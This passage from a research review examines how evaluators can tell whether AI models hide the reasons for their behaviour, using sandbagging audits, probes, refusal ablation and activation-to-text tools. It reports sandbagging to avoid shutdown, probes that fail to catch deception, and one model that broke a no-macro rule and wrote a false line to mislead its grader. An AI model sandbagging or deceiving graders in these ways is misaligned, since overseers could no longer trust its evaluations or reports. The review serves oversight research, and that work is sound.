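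Rewarding confessions may not work in the most important cases, because the judge usually cannot confirm whether the model misbehaved and can reward only a confession that looks honest. A model can score well by admitting some minor faults and omitting a subtle violation that the judge would never detect. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is generally easier than inventing a lie that survives scrutiny. This is plausible for a blatant hack but less so for an omission, which requires no invention. They also acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

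An increase in confessions does not prove that the model was withholding before. Barak and colleagues found that training mainly turned statements of uncertainty about bad behaviour into clear admissions. The training rewarded admissions, but it also gave the model practice at checking its own answers. A cleaner test would take a model that has finished this training and vary only what it expects to happen after it confesses.

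Differences between two trained models are even harder to attribute to incentives. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small Qwen model, using problems that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on solving the problem, so admitting failure earned nothing. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. In the most extreme of several follow-up tests, ten runs continued from the same saved state with only the random sampling changed, and their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

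These models all had the same amount to lose by admitting an error. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before an admission made admissions more frequent. Telling the model as well that its attempt was wrong did not make them more consistent. A model that does not admit an error may therefore be missing a formatting cue. Feng and colleagues note that their results do not show whether such a model had recognised its error.

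### Asking the same question many times

Detectives ask a suspect to repeat a story because liars tend to contradict themselves. An evaluator can similarly ask a model to explain one decision many times, either in separate conversations or by branching the original conversation and asking in several ways. The explanations often change depending on how the question is asked.

Some of that variation does not indicate withholding. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies how people and models work out the unstated contrast in a why-question. Someone who asks "Why did you reject this applicant?" may want to know why the model did not accept the applicant, or why it rejected this one and not another, and the true answers can differ. A prompt can also impose a structure on the explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that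 their own verdict on it would change. When the prompt told them to identify the important words first, their edits looked more like human explanations but reflected the models' actual decisions less well.

If the evaluator rules out these causes and the explanations still do not converge, the model could be either confabulating or lying. A confabulating model has no record of what caused its behavior, so it builds a new story each time from whatever the question makes prominent. A lying model in a separate conversation cannot see its earlier lie, so it would also have to invent another. In both cases the stories vary and omit the real reason. Inconsistency therefore shows that most of the explanations are unreliable, but not whether the model is lying or confabulating.

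Consistency between models is no better as a test. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), models explained why a request had been denied when several rules forbade it. In one version, the actual reason was the first applicable rule on the list. Five open models most often named a rule against writing to unknown domains, although it was never the first to apply. When any two of them each gave a single reason, their reasons matched 60% to 80% of the time, compared with the 37% to 48% expected by chance. They agreed because they favored the same important-sounding reasons.

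Anthropic's Haiku named the first applicable rule in 96% of its single-reason explanations. When the researchers reversed the list, its most frequently named rule changed in 92% of cases. The explanations changed because the deciding rule had changed, so this inconsistency was a sign that they were accurate. It does not prove introspection, since the rules and their order were in the prompt.

Agreement is also hard to interpret when the question hints at a fault. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which text a teenager had written, then explained their mistakes after learning the truth. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 separate conversations. DeepSeek V4 talked about stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when the texts carried no identifying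 information. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of how the model judged. But its comparison cannot rule out that DeepSeek V4 did rely heavily on stereotypes and was right to say so.

Repeatedly asking a model for its reasons is more useful if the evaluator also assigns the cause at random, as in the forced-choice tests, and then checks whether changing what the model stands to lose changes how often it names the real cause. If the evaluator only repeats the question, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) is right that reading more transcripts can never settle whether the process that wrote an explanation used the cause the explanation omitted.

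## Training the model to show what it can do or explain

If questioning a model doesn't reveal what it can do or explain, an evaluator can try training it. Suppose a model fails nearly every problem in a chemistry test, then solves most of them after training on one worked solution. One solution can't contain that much chemistry, so the model probably had the skill already. If it needed 50,000 solutions, the training may have taught it chemistry. Similarly, a model that starts giving its real reasons after a handful of examples probably had access to those reasons already, but if it needs much more training, the training may have given it that access.

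There is some direct evidence that models learn facts faster when they already partly know them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. Early in training, the model learned 21.1% of the codes it already had some latent knowledge of per pass through the data, compared with 9.7% of the others. But it kept learning the unfamiliar codes too, and a twofold difference in speed is too small to show whether a model had latent knowledge in any single case.

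The type of training also doesn't settle whether the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

### Models that hide a skill until they see a password

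Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real capability on an evaluation. Developers use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few. To find out whether a detection method works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. They usually create such models by password-locking, or training a model to do badly on a task unless a password appears in the prompt. Adding the password then shows what the model can do.

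*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the locked skills, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject area. Reinforcement learning often worked too. It was less reliable, but it needs only someone who can judge the answers.

Recovering the skill without any training is even better evidence that the model had it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) reset one component of the activations in eleven password-locked models to match an honest reference, without changing the weights. This closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores. When they worked out the component from grade-school science questions, the method also recovered hazardous knowledge, which those questions could not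 have taught. However, the component differed depending on whether the sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which is a problem for an evaluator who doesn't know why a model is underperforming.

### The auditing game

In these studies the researchers knew which models were locked. But in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues reported a game in which a red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team had to tell them apart. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

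In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and named Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, as the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a determined red team can defeat tests that rely on behaviour alone.

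One of the false alarms was a case of real inability. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. (The rules required high confidence to win, so the team may have exaggerated.)

The activation evidence was better than the blue team realised. The team's deception probes, trained on activations from models playing honest or dishonest characters, gave Cedar elevated scores on many tests. Later analysis showed that these scores fell when Cedar received its password, and that its increase in correct answers did not fully explain the drop. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives, and they failed on the other sandbagger, Oak. The blue team could not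 reliably tell which scores to trust, so it largely ignored them.

In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. It took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, trained each model on it many times, and kept whichever version scored highest on the test. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one benign model, Maple. But the team dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, which underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles. The team ran out of time to train Oak on those puzzles. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the puzzles, and lowered its estimate that Oak was underperforming deliberately from 93% to 49%. It therefore finished with two right out of five.

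Taylor and colleagues later completed the missing runs. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models wherever they had been hiding it. But some benign models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science, and so did an honest reference model on a set of reasoning problems. Keeping the highest-scoring version probably inflated these gains, since some versions score well by luck.

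Two results show how the argument from training can go wrong. Seeing one game taught most of the models to be almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Training also raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. An evaluator who took the whole gain from training as hidden ability would have overestimated the sandbagging by a factor of nearly three.

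### Why removing underperformance is easier than proving it

An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it was underperforming. They can train every model on a correct demonstration before measuring it. If a benign model also improves, that is harmless because its first score was an underestimate too. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a short-term measure.

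Proving that a model was sandbagging is harder, because the evaluator must also rule out other reasons for its improvement, such as learning the expected answer format or picking up a better method from the demonstration. Researchers can check a password-locked model by supplying the password, but they can't do this with a model that started sandbagging by itself, because it has no password.

Even a correct verdict in the auditing game would not have shown a motive. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to do badly, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that they had no clear conception of themselves as underperforming. Their behavior is therefore closer to trained non-disclosure than to strategic withholding. It might also be harder to train a strategic model to stop underperforming, since it could perform well whenever it suspected training and underperform elsewhere. For open-ended work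 such as research, evaluators may have no correct demonstration to train the model on.

### A statistical test for strategic underperformance

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, tried to detect the strategy itself from a sequence of test scores. A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choices between actions with uncertain rewards. In their version, an agent chooses one of five actions on each of 50 tests. Each response gets a danger score from 0 to 90, and the agent's goal is to score high. But if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise, it can act freely for some time after the tests.

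The agent's best plan is usually to hold back. With a limit of 1,000, it takes its most dangerous action for the first 5 to 10 tests, then switches mostly to safer ones. With a limit of 200, it has to switch much sooner.

The statistical test compares how well two explanations fit the scores:

L = P(scores if the agent always takes the weakest action) / P(scores if it follows the best sandbagging plan)

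A high L favours incompetence over sandbagging, and each new score multiplies L by that score's likelihood ratio. For example, the most dangerous action scores 90 in 75% of cases and 0 in 1%, while the weakest action scores 90 in 1% of cases and 0 in 95%. If the sandbagging plan starts with the most dangerous action, a first score of 90 therefore makes L 75 times smaller, and a first score of 0 makes it 95 times larger.

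In simulations with a limit of 500, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. When the limit was 100 and the agent could expect another 100 steps of freedom, the test was almost useless, because the agent had to be so cautious that both explanations predicted nearly the same scores. Evaluators have the same problem with a real model that imitates a weaker one well.

The test is a long way from practical use. It needs the exact probability of every score under each action, and it assumes that the agent follows the best plan. The incompetent agent is also an extreme case because it always takes the weakest action, whereas a real model may be mediocre. But the test checks whether performance depends on the consequences, which training cannot reveal. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping models unaware of how strict the limit is. An evaluator could also tell a model about different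 limits and see whether its scores change with them.

### Training models to explain themselves

The same argument should apply when an explanation is missing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used multiple-choice questions with a short hint at the end, such as "Hint: A". They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint, then trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. In a second task, Qwen had to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of its activations. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen.

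| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Qwen, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Effect of replacing activations | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |

The table gives the share of predictions that were completely correct. The untrained scores probably understate what Qwen knew. The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half of them. A model that always predicted no change could therefore have been right up to half the time, so some of the improvement probably came from learning what kind of reply the question called for.

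The comparison with Llama is more informative, because Llama could learn everything the training data showed about how Qwen tends to react to hints and still finished 25 points behind. But Llama comes from a different family, and similar models are better at predicting each other. In another experiment in the study, models learned to describe what patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represented. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), so at least on that task the advantage was not unique to the model being explained.

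Another complication is that, as Blandfort and Pawar found, a model trained to describe itself may describe how it behaved before the training changed it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, turned this into an experiment:

1. They recorded how removing a hint changed Qwen3-8B's answers.
2. They trained the model to report those changes, while a second part of the training held its ordinary answers close to the originals.
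3. The answers drifted a little anyway, so they recorded the changes again.
4. They looked at the questions where the old and new records disagreed, to see which of the two the model's explanations matched.

The explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of these cases, although all the training examples described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in stories from an internet forum and 63% for deciding whether to refuse a request. Without the second part of the training, the model's answers drifted much further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

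Guo and colleagues also taught the model answers to nonsense questions without showing it how to explain them. The model correctly predicted how removing the hint would affect those answers 90.5% of the time. A version that had learned to explain hints but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's answers no better than chance.

Training can work even when the example explanations come from another model. When all the examples came from Llama, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, Qwen still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's. However, its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

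### Whether training reveals access, creates it or teaches a better guess

A model that had only learned to guess from its training examples should have kept describing the old behaviour, so the explanations that Guo and colleagues obtained must depend on something that changes along with the model's answers. To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the drifted model's behaviour and explanations. The fresh copy predicted the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model predicted itself correctly about 88% of the time. This is a much harder test than the comparison with Llama, because the fresh copy was nearly identical to the drifted model.

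This control, training another model on the same data, is the best way to tell what trained explanations show. Belinda Li, an author of both studies, includes it in her definition of privileged access in *Introspective Interpretability* and requires that both models have equal resources for training and answering. If the other model does just as well, the training probably taught the original model to guess better. If the original model has an advantage from the first few examples, it probably already had privileged access. If the advantage appears only after long training, the training may have created that access.

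By that standard, training in the hint experiments seems more likely to have created an ability than to have revealed one. Guo and colleagues trained on about 12,600 questions, and before training the model scored only 14% to 18% across their three tasks, even with examples in the prompt. Atkinson and colleagues linked accurate reports of product preferences to storage in earlier layers, and tested that link by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller Qwen3 model. These versions reported their preferences much more accurately than versions in which later layers were also trained, although all the versions had learned to make the choices well. Training may therefore create access to information by changing where a model stores it.

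The ability that the hint experiments created is also narrower than access to a reason. The question names the hint and asks what would happen without it. A model can answer by working out how it would respond without the hint, much like the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. The answer gives real information about the model, but an evaluator could get it more reliably by removing the hint and asking again. This ability doesn't help an evaluator find a reason nobody has thought of.

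Results from less artificial settings are weaker. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved explanations by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. In their own study of unexpected behaviour in everyday conversations, training models to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. Zeng and colleagues also got gains from training, but these showed no consistent own-model advantage. There is little evidence yet that training teaches models to do more than guess better about their everyday behaviour.

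Training can also make an explanation true by changing the behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does this deliberately, training either a model's stated rules to fit its responses or its responses to fit the rules. When the responses are trained to fit the rules, a model that first gave a false reason might end up acting on it. An evaluator who saw only that the explanation and behaviour matched after training could conclude that the model had been honest all along. Evaluators should therefore measure the behaviour before and after training, as Guo and colleagues did.

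None of these experiments involved a model that had a reason to hide anything. To look for withholding, an evaluator could train a model to explain a few harmless decisions, then ask it about the suspicious one. If it names the real cause and a second model with the same training does not, the first model probably had the information before the training. If it still gives a false reason, the result is hard to interpret, because the model could have learned to explain its harmless decisions while withholding the real cause of the suspicious one. Oak similarly improved on other tasks after training but kept failing the hacking puzzles.

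## Looking inside the model for suppressed or concealed reports

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also search its activations for the missing report. Finding the information there doesn't prove that the model can report it, as Ferrara's probes showed. It is more informative when an answer seems to form inside the model and then fades before reaching the output.

### Answers that fade in the last layers

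A model multiplies its final activations by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens applies the same steps to the activations of an earlier layer. It computes softmax(Wh), where W is the unembedding matrix and h is that layer's activation vector. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it cannot learn to pick up information that never appears in the model's output. But the model was not trained to produce readable answers in its earlier layers, so the probabilities are only a rough guide.

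Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the lens in their experiment that removed an injected concept before questioning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They began the reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" at each of the 64 layers. The injection covered layers 21 to 42, but no sign of it appeared in the answer until about layer 48. Around layers 58 to 62, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then reduced it, to 0.3% when the prompt contained no background document, so the output alone would have suggested that Qwen had not detected the injection.

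The document that raised this figure to 39.9% explained how a model might use its stored activations, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. An equally upbeat text about growing vegetables on a balcony helped much less, so the document's encouraging tone was not the reason it worked. Across the tested prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while random noise of the same size raised it by only 0.24, so the effect did not come from just any disturbance. A less reassuring control used questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections moved the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from shifting answers the model was unsure of.

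Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the late fading but did not test any of them directly. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the training text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

The effect of wording fits the first of these. Qwen's accuracy was between 68% and 84%, depending on the document, when it was told only that some concept might become more "salient" and asked whether one seemed so, and between 42% and 70% when it was given an accurate description of the injection. If training had taught the model to deny having inner states, wording that avoids the subject should raise accuracy. But the vague question is also easier, since a lingering trace of the concept could make it seem salient even if the model hadn't detected that it was injected.

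Llama-3.3-70B reacted to the document in the opposite way. Accuracy here is the average of how often the model says yes after an injection and how often it says no without one. Llama scored 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, because with the document it claimed an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. Those figures imply that it said yes in about 73% of the trials with an injection. An evaluator who counted only admissions would have judged the model very candid, even though it claimed injections more often when there were none.

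### Removing the tendency to refuse

A second way to look for a suppressed report is to remove whatever may be suppressing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this with refusal ablation, which works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones.
2. Subtract one average from the other at each layer. The difference, r, is the refusal direction.
3. While the model runs, replace each activation vector h with h − w(h·r / r·r)r. The fraction measures how far h points along r, and w sets how much of that to remove. At w = 1, nothing along r remains.

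A model altered in this way refuses far fewer harmful requests. The researchers suspected that it would also report more injected concepts, because post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. In Gemma 3 27B, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the model both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, by varying amounts. Removing a random direction generally did not help.

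The researchers computed the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it contains no information about which trials had an injection. The additional correct reports must therefore draw on information that was already in the model, which supports the case for trained non-disclosure.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies to prefer replies that affirmed some equivalent of inner states over replies that denied it. All five then detected more injections at the strength tested, with false alarms still near zero. Training the models to sound emotional sharply increased false alarms, and training them to sound tentative had no effect, so the improvement depended on whether the preferred replies affirmed or denied inner states. The models are also unlikely to have denied injections strategically, because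 they had nothing obvious to gain by it.

Before post-training, though, Gemma reported detecting something in about 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection, so training did not simply suppress reports that had been accurate. Post-training seems to have taught it both to distinguish trials with an injection from those without and not to report the difference.

### Whether the ablation only loosens a bias towards "no"

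The rival explanation is that removing the refusal direction merely makes the model more likely to say yes. The same study shows that an internal change can have this effect. When the researchers took trials with no injection and set the "gate" components behind Gemma's default "no" to the levels they reach during injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. But the gates still worked after refusal ablation, so the ablation must act in some other way.

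Psychologists separate bias from sensitivity with signal detection theory. Suppose that a model has an internal signal that varies from trial to trial and is higher on average after an injection, and that it says yes whenever the signal passes a threshold. Its sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Lowering the threshold raises both rates and leaves d′ as it was.

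| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, unaltered | 10.8% | 0.0% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 |

If the ablation only lowered Gemma's threshold, d′ was already 1.8 beforehand. A hit rate of 10.8% would then correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, or one in 860. A rate that low would become implausible only after roughly 2,600 control trials without a false alarm. Unless the 0% false-alarm rate comes from about that many trials, the figures are compatible with a change in threshold alone.

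A lower threshold does not explain Qwen's results as easily. If Qwen's d′ had been 2.2 from the start, it should have detected about 23% of injections at its original false-alarm rate, but it detected only 0.3%. The document seems to have allowed information to reach the answer that did not reach it before. This calculation is rough because the Qwen figures are probabilities averaged over nine concepts rather than counts of answers.

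The altered Gemma said yes about nine times as often with an injection as without one. A model with no information about the injection would say yes equally often in both cases, however strong its bias towards yes. So if the ablation only lowered the threshold for saying yes, as the rival explanation holds, the model already had the information, and training had set the threshold so high that the model rarely reported it. That still counts as trained non-disclosure. It is unclear whether training taught the model to deny inner states in particular or only to say no to strange questions, though the preference experiment favours the first.

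False alarms matter more for an evaluator than they did in the experiment. If half of all trials contain an injection, about 90% of the altered Gemma's claims are right. If a hidden influence were present in only one decision in a hundred, and the same rates held, about 8% of its claims would be right. Refusal ablation would then help find cases worth investigating, but a claim from the altered model would be weak evidence of a hidden influence.

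### How a deception probe works

Researchers use refusal ablation to find what a model would say without suppression, and deception probes to detect signs that the model is misleading someone. To build a probe, they collect replies they have labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's activations for each, and fit weights so that a weighted sum of the activations is high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. They then score new replies with the same weights, often averaging over the tokens.

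A common measure of a probe is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. To use the probe, someone also has to choose a threshold, usually by deciding how many honest replies they are willing to flag by mistake.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes of this kind to detect deception in general, including replies that mislead without lying. Probes with this broad target would suit missing explanations, which often contain no false statement. One of their test settings, which other researchers have also used, casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. Alpha receives an inside tip and might trade on it, against company policy. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information.

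Smith and colleagues doubt that such settings can validate a probe, because the model may only be playing a role, as in the MASK scenarios. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had most likely written various prompts, its answer was very often an AI safety researcher or an engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely for prompts from real users.

Evaluators can avoid some of this ambiguity by labelling a reply deceptive when the model's reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. But every deceptive example then contains text about deceiving, so a probe could score just as well by recognising only that text. Such a probe would miss a model that hid its reasons without writing about it, which is the case where evaluators most need a probe.

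Smith and colleagues also point out that a probe can work only if deceptive replies have something in common inside the model. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because the attack emerges from the program's search. Deception might similarly be a pattern in a model's behavior with no single internal sign. They regard this as an open empirical question.

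### What probes respond to instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes, including versions of the Goldowsky-Dill probe. They had three models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 replies. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

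In this set, a probe could tell true replies from false ones just by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore also paired those instructions with the assistant's true reply, so that the true and false replies came after the same instructions. Many of the probes then failed to tell them apart.

To find out why, the researchers built three tests in which the truth came with something that usually accompanies a lie:

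- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer became the more likely continuation.
- Belief: the instructions gave the model a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who might or might not say so.
- Compliance: the model had to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

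Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Some had evidently learned to detect disobedience or improbable wording, which coincided with lying in their training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests.

The compliance result is a particular problem for diagnosing missing reasons. A model that leaves out a reason because it was trained to is, in a sense, following instructions, so a probe that tracks compliance may rate it as honest. The study's definition of a lie has the same gap as MASK's, because it treats a trained falsehood as the model's belief if the model also states it as an ordinary assistant.

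Other uses of probes have had the same weakness. The probes in the auditing game also reacted to harmless habits, and the directions that Hao and colleagues used barely distinguished reasons the model usually hid from ones it disclosed more readily. An evaluator could test a probe on decisions whose causes researchers assigned at random. If the probe's score rises when the model leaves out a factor that affected its decision, but not when it leaves out one that had no effect, the probe is responding to the omission of a real cause and not just to the topic or tone.

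### Turning deception features up and down

Steering is a more direct test than reading a score. If a model is hiding something, weakening whatever it uses to deceive should make it tell the truth. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) tried this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, which people or other models label according to the text that activates them. They selected features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods".

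Berg and colleagues told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials with two to four of the deception and role-play features turned down, and in 16% with the features turned up. They infer that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences, rather than when they claim to have them. If that were right, the standard denial of experience would be a case of withholding.

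They support this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, which suggests that the features are related to honesty in general. But both scores come from altered models, so they don't show that turning the features down made the model more honest than it normally is. Turning them up may just have made the answers worse.

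Without the instruction to focus on focus, the model never claimed to have experiences, whichever way the researchers steered it. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the steering did not just switch off a trained ban on such claims, since that should have produced claims under any prompt. But the same reasoning also counts against concealment. If the model ordinarily denied being conscious while believing that it was, turning down deception should have exposed that belief in an ordinary conversation too. Berg and colleagues could reply that the experience exists only while the model attends to itself, but the experiment doesn't test this. They acknowledge that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play.

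When researchers ablated refusal, they knew which trials had an injection, so they could count how many of the new admissions were false. Nobody can do that for claims of consciousness, so a rise from 16% to 96% could mean that the model has become more honest or more willing to agree.

The labels on such features may also be unreliable. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features labeled as related to deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying in one setting, although an insider-trading setting showed clearer patterns. The study suggests that the automatic labels may be poor, or that deception involves too many of the model's components for any one feature to capture.

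### Translating activations into text

Probes and features can find only what someone thought to train or label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English, without anyone first deciding what to look for. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

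1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector accurately.

Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

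Anthropic used the method to audit two models before release, and the audit of Claude Mythos Preview found an apparent sign of concealment. In a training transcript that also appears in the model's system card, the task forbade macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Nothing it wrote explained why. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead it.

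The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found a case that looked similar but probably wasn't. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive. According to the descriptions, it worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate tracing method confirmed this by showing that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's. An evaluator who searched the descriptions for the word "deception" would have accused the model of more than the evidence supports.

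The descriptions also often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these errors less frequent. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

### Why a good description may explain nothing

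In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the problem is not limited to occasional inventions, because training rewards a description for letting the reconstructor find the right vector, and a description can do that without being right about what the activation does. Their example is a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, the clause about softening bad news could be false or missing with little effect on the score. They also object to how Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented the method to the public, as turning Claude's thoughts into text, because readers may take the output for testimony.

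Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by changing them. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. So the state the descriptions identified did influence the choice.

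Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. Adding the vector may work like adding a sentence to the prompt, which the model would respond to whatever role the original state had played. Their second objection, which is more serious for diagnosis, is that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour, such as planning a rhyme, and hardest for hidden motives, where nobody knows the truth. In a partial exception, AI agents with the tool were better than those without it at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, even when the agents couldn't see its training data. But the researchers had planted that flaw and could check the agents' answers against it, which they couldn't do with a motive the model had developed by itself.

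Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening. They also propose that auditors publish how often the tool's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims that can't be checked.

In the macro case, the script does contain a false line, and only the motive is in doubt. To test the motive, researchers could edit the descriptions to remove any mention of misleading a grader, steer the model with the difference, and see whether it stops adding the line. If it did, the state originally described probably helped produce the line. But the verbaliser is a separate network that reads the model's activations, so its success would not show that Mythos Preview could have reported the motive itself.

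## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

None of these tests alone identifies the cause of a missing reason, so an evaluator has to combine their results. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule. The evaluator gives each possible cause a starting probability (the prior), multiplies it by how probable each test result would be if that cause were the real one (the likelihood), and rescales the products to add up to 1. The example below applies these steps to an invented case with illustrative numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones.

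### A leaked answer key

A model taking a multiple-choice pharmacology test has access to a leaked answer key that contains some errors. On one question, the key wrongly lists D, and the model answers D, explaining that the kidneys clear the drug slowly. It gives the correct answer, B, in all 50 runs without the key, but answers D in 48 of 50 runs with it. When the evaluator asks what caused it to choose D and leaves plenty of room for a reply, the model gives the kidney explanation again.

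That establishes influence and omission, and it rules out a misread question or a cramped format. Strategic withholding, trained non-disclosure and inability to report remain. The evaluator gives them priors of 10%, 40% and 50%, then gets three results from a larger set of similar questions:

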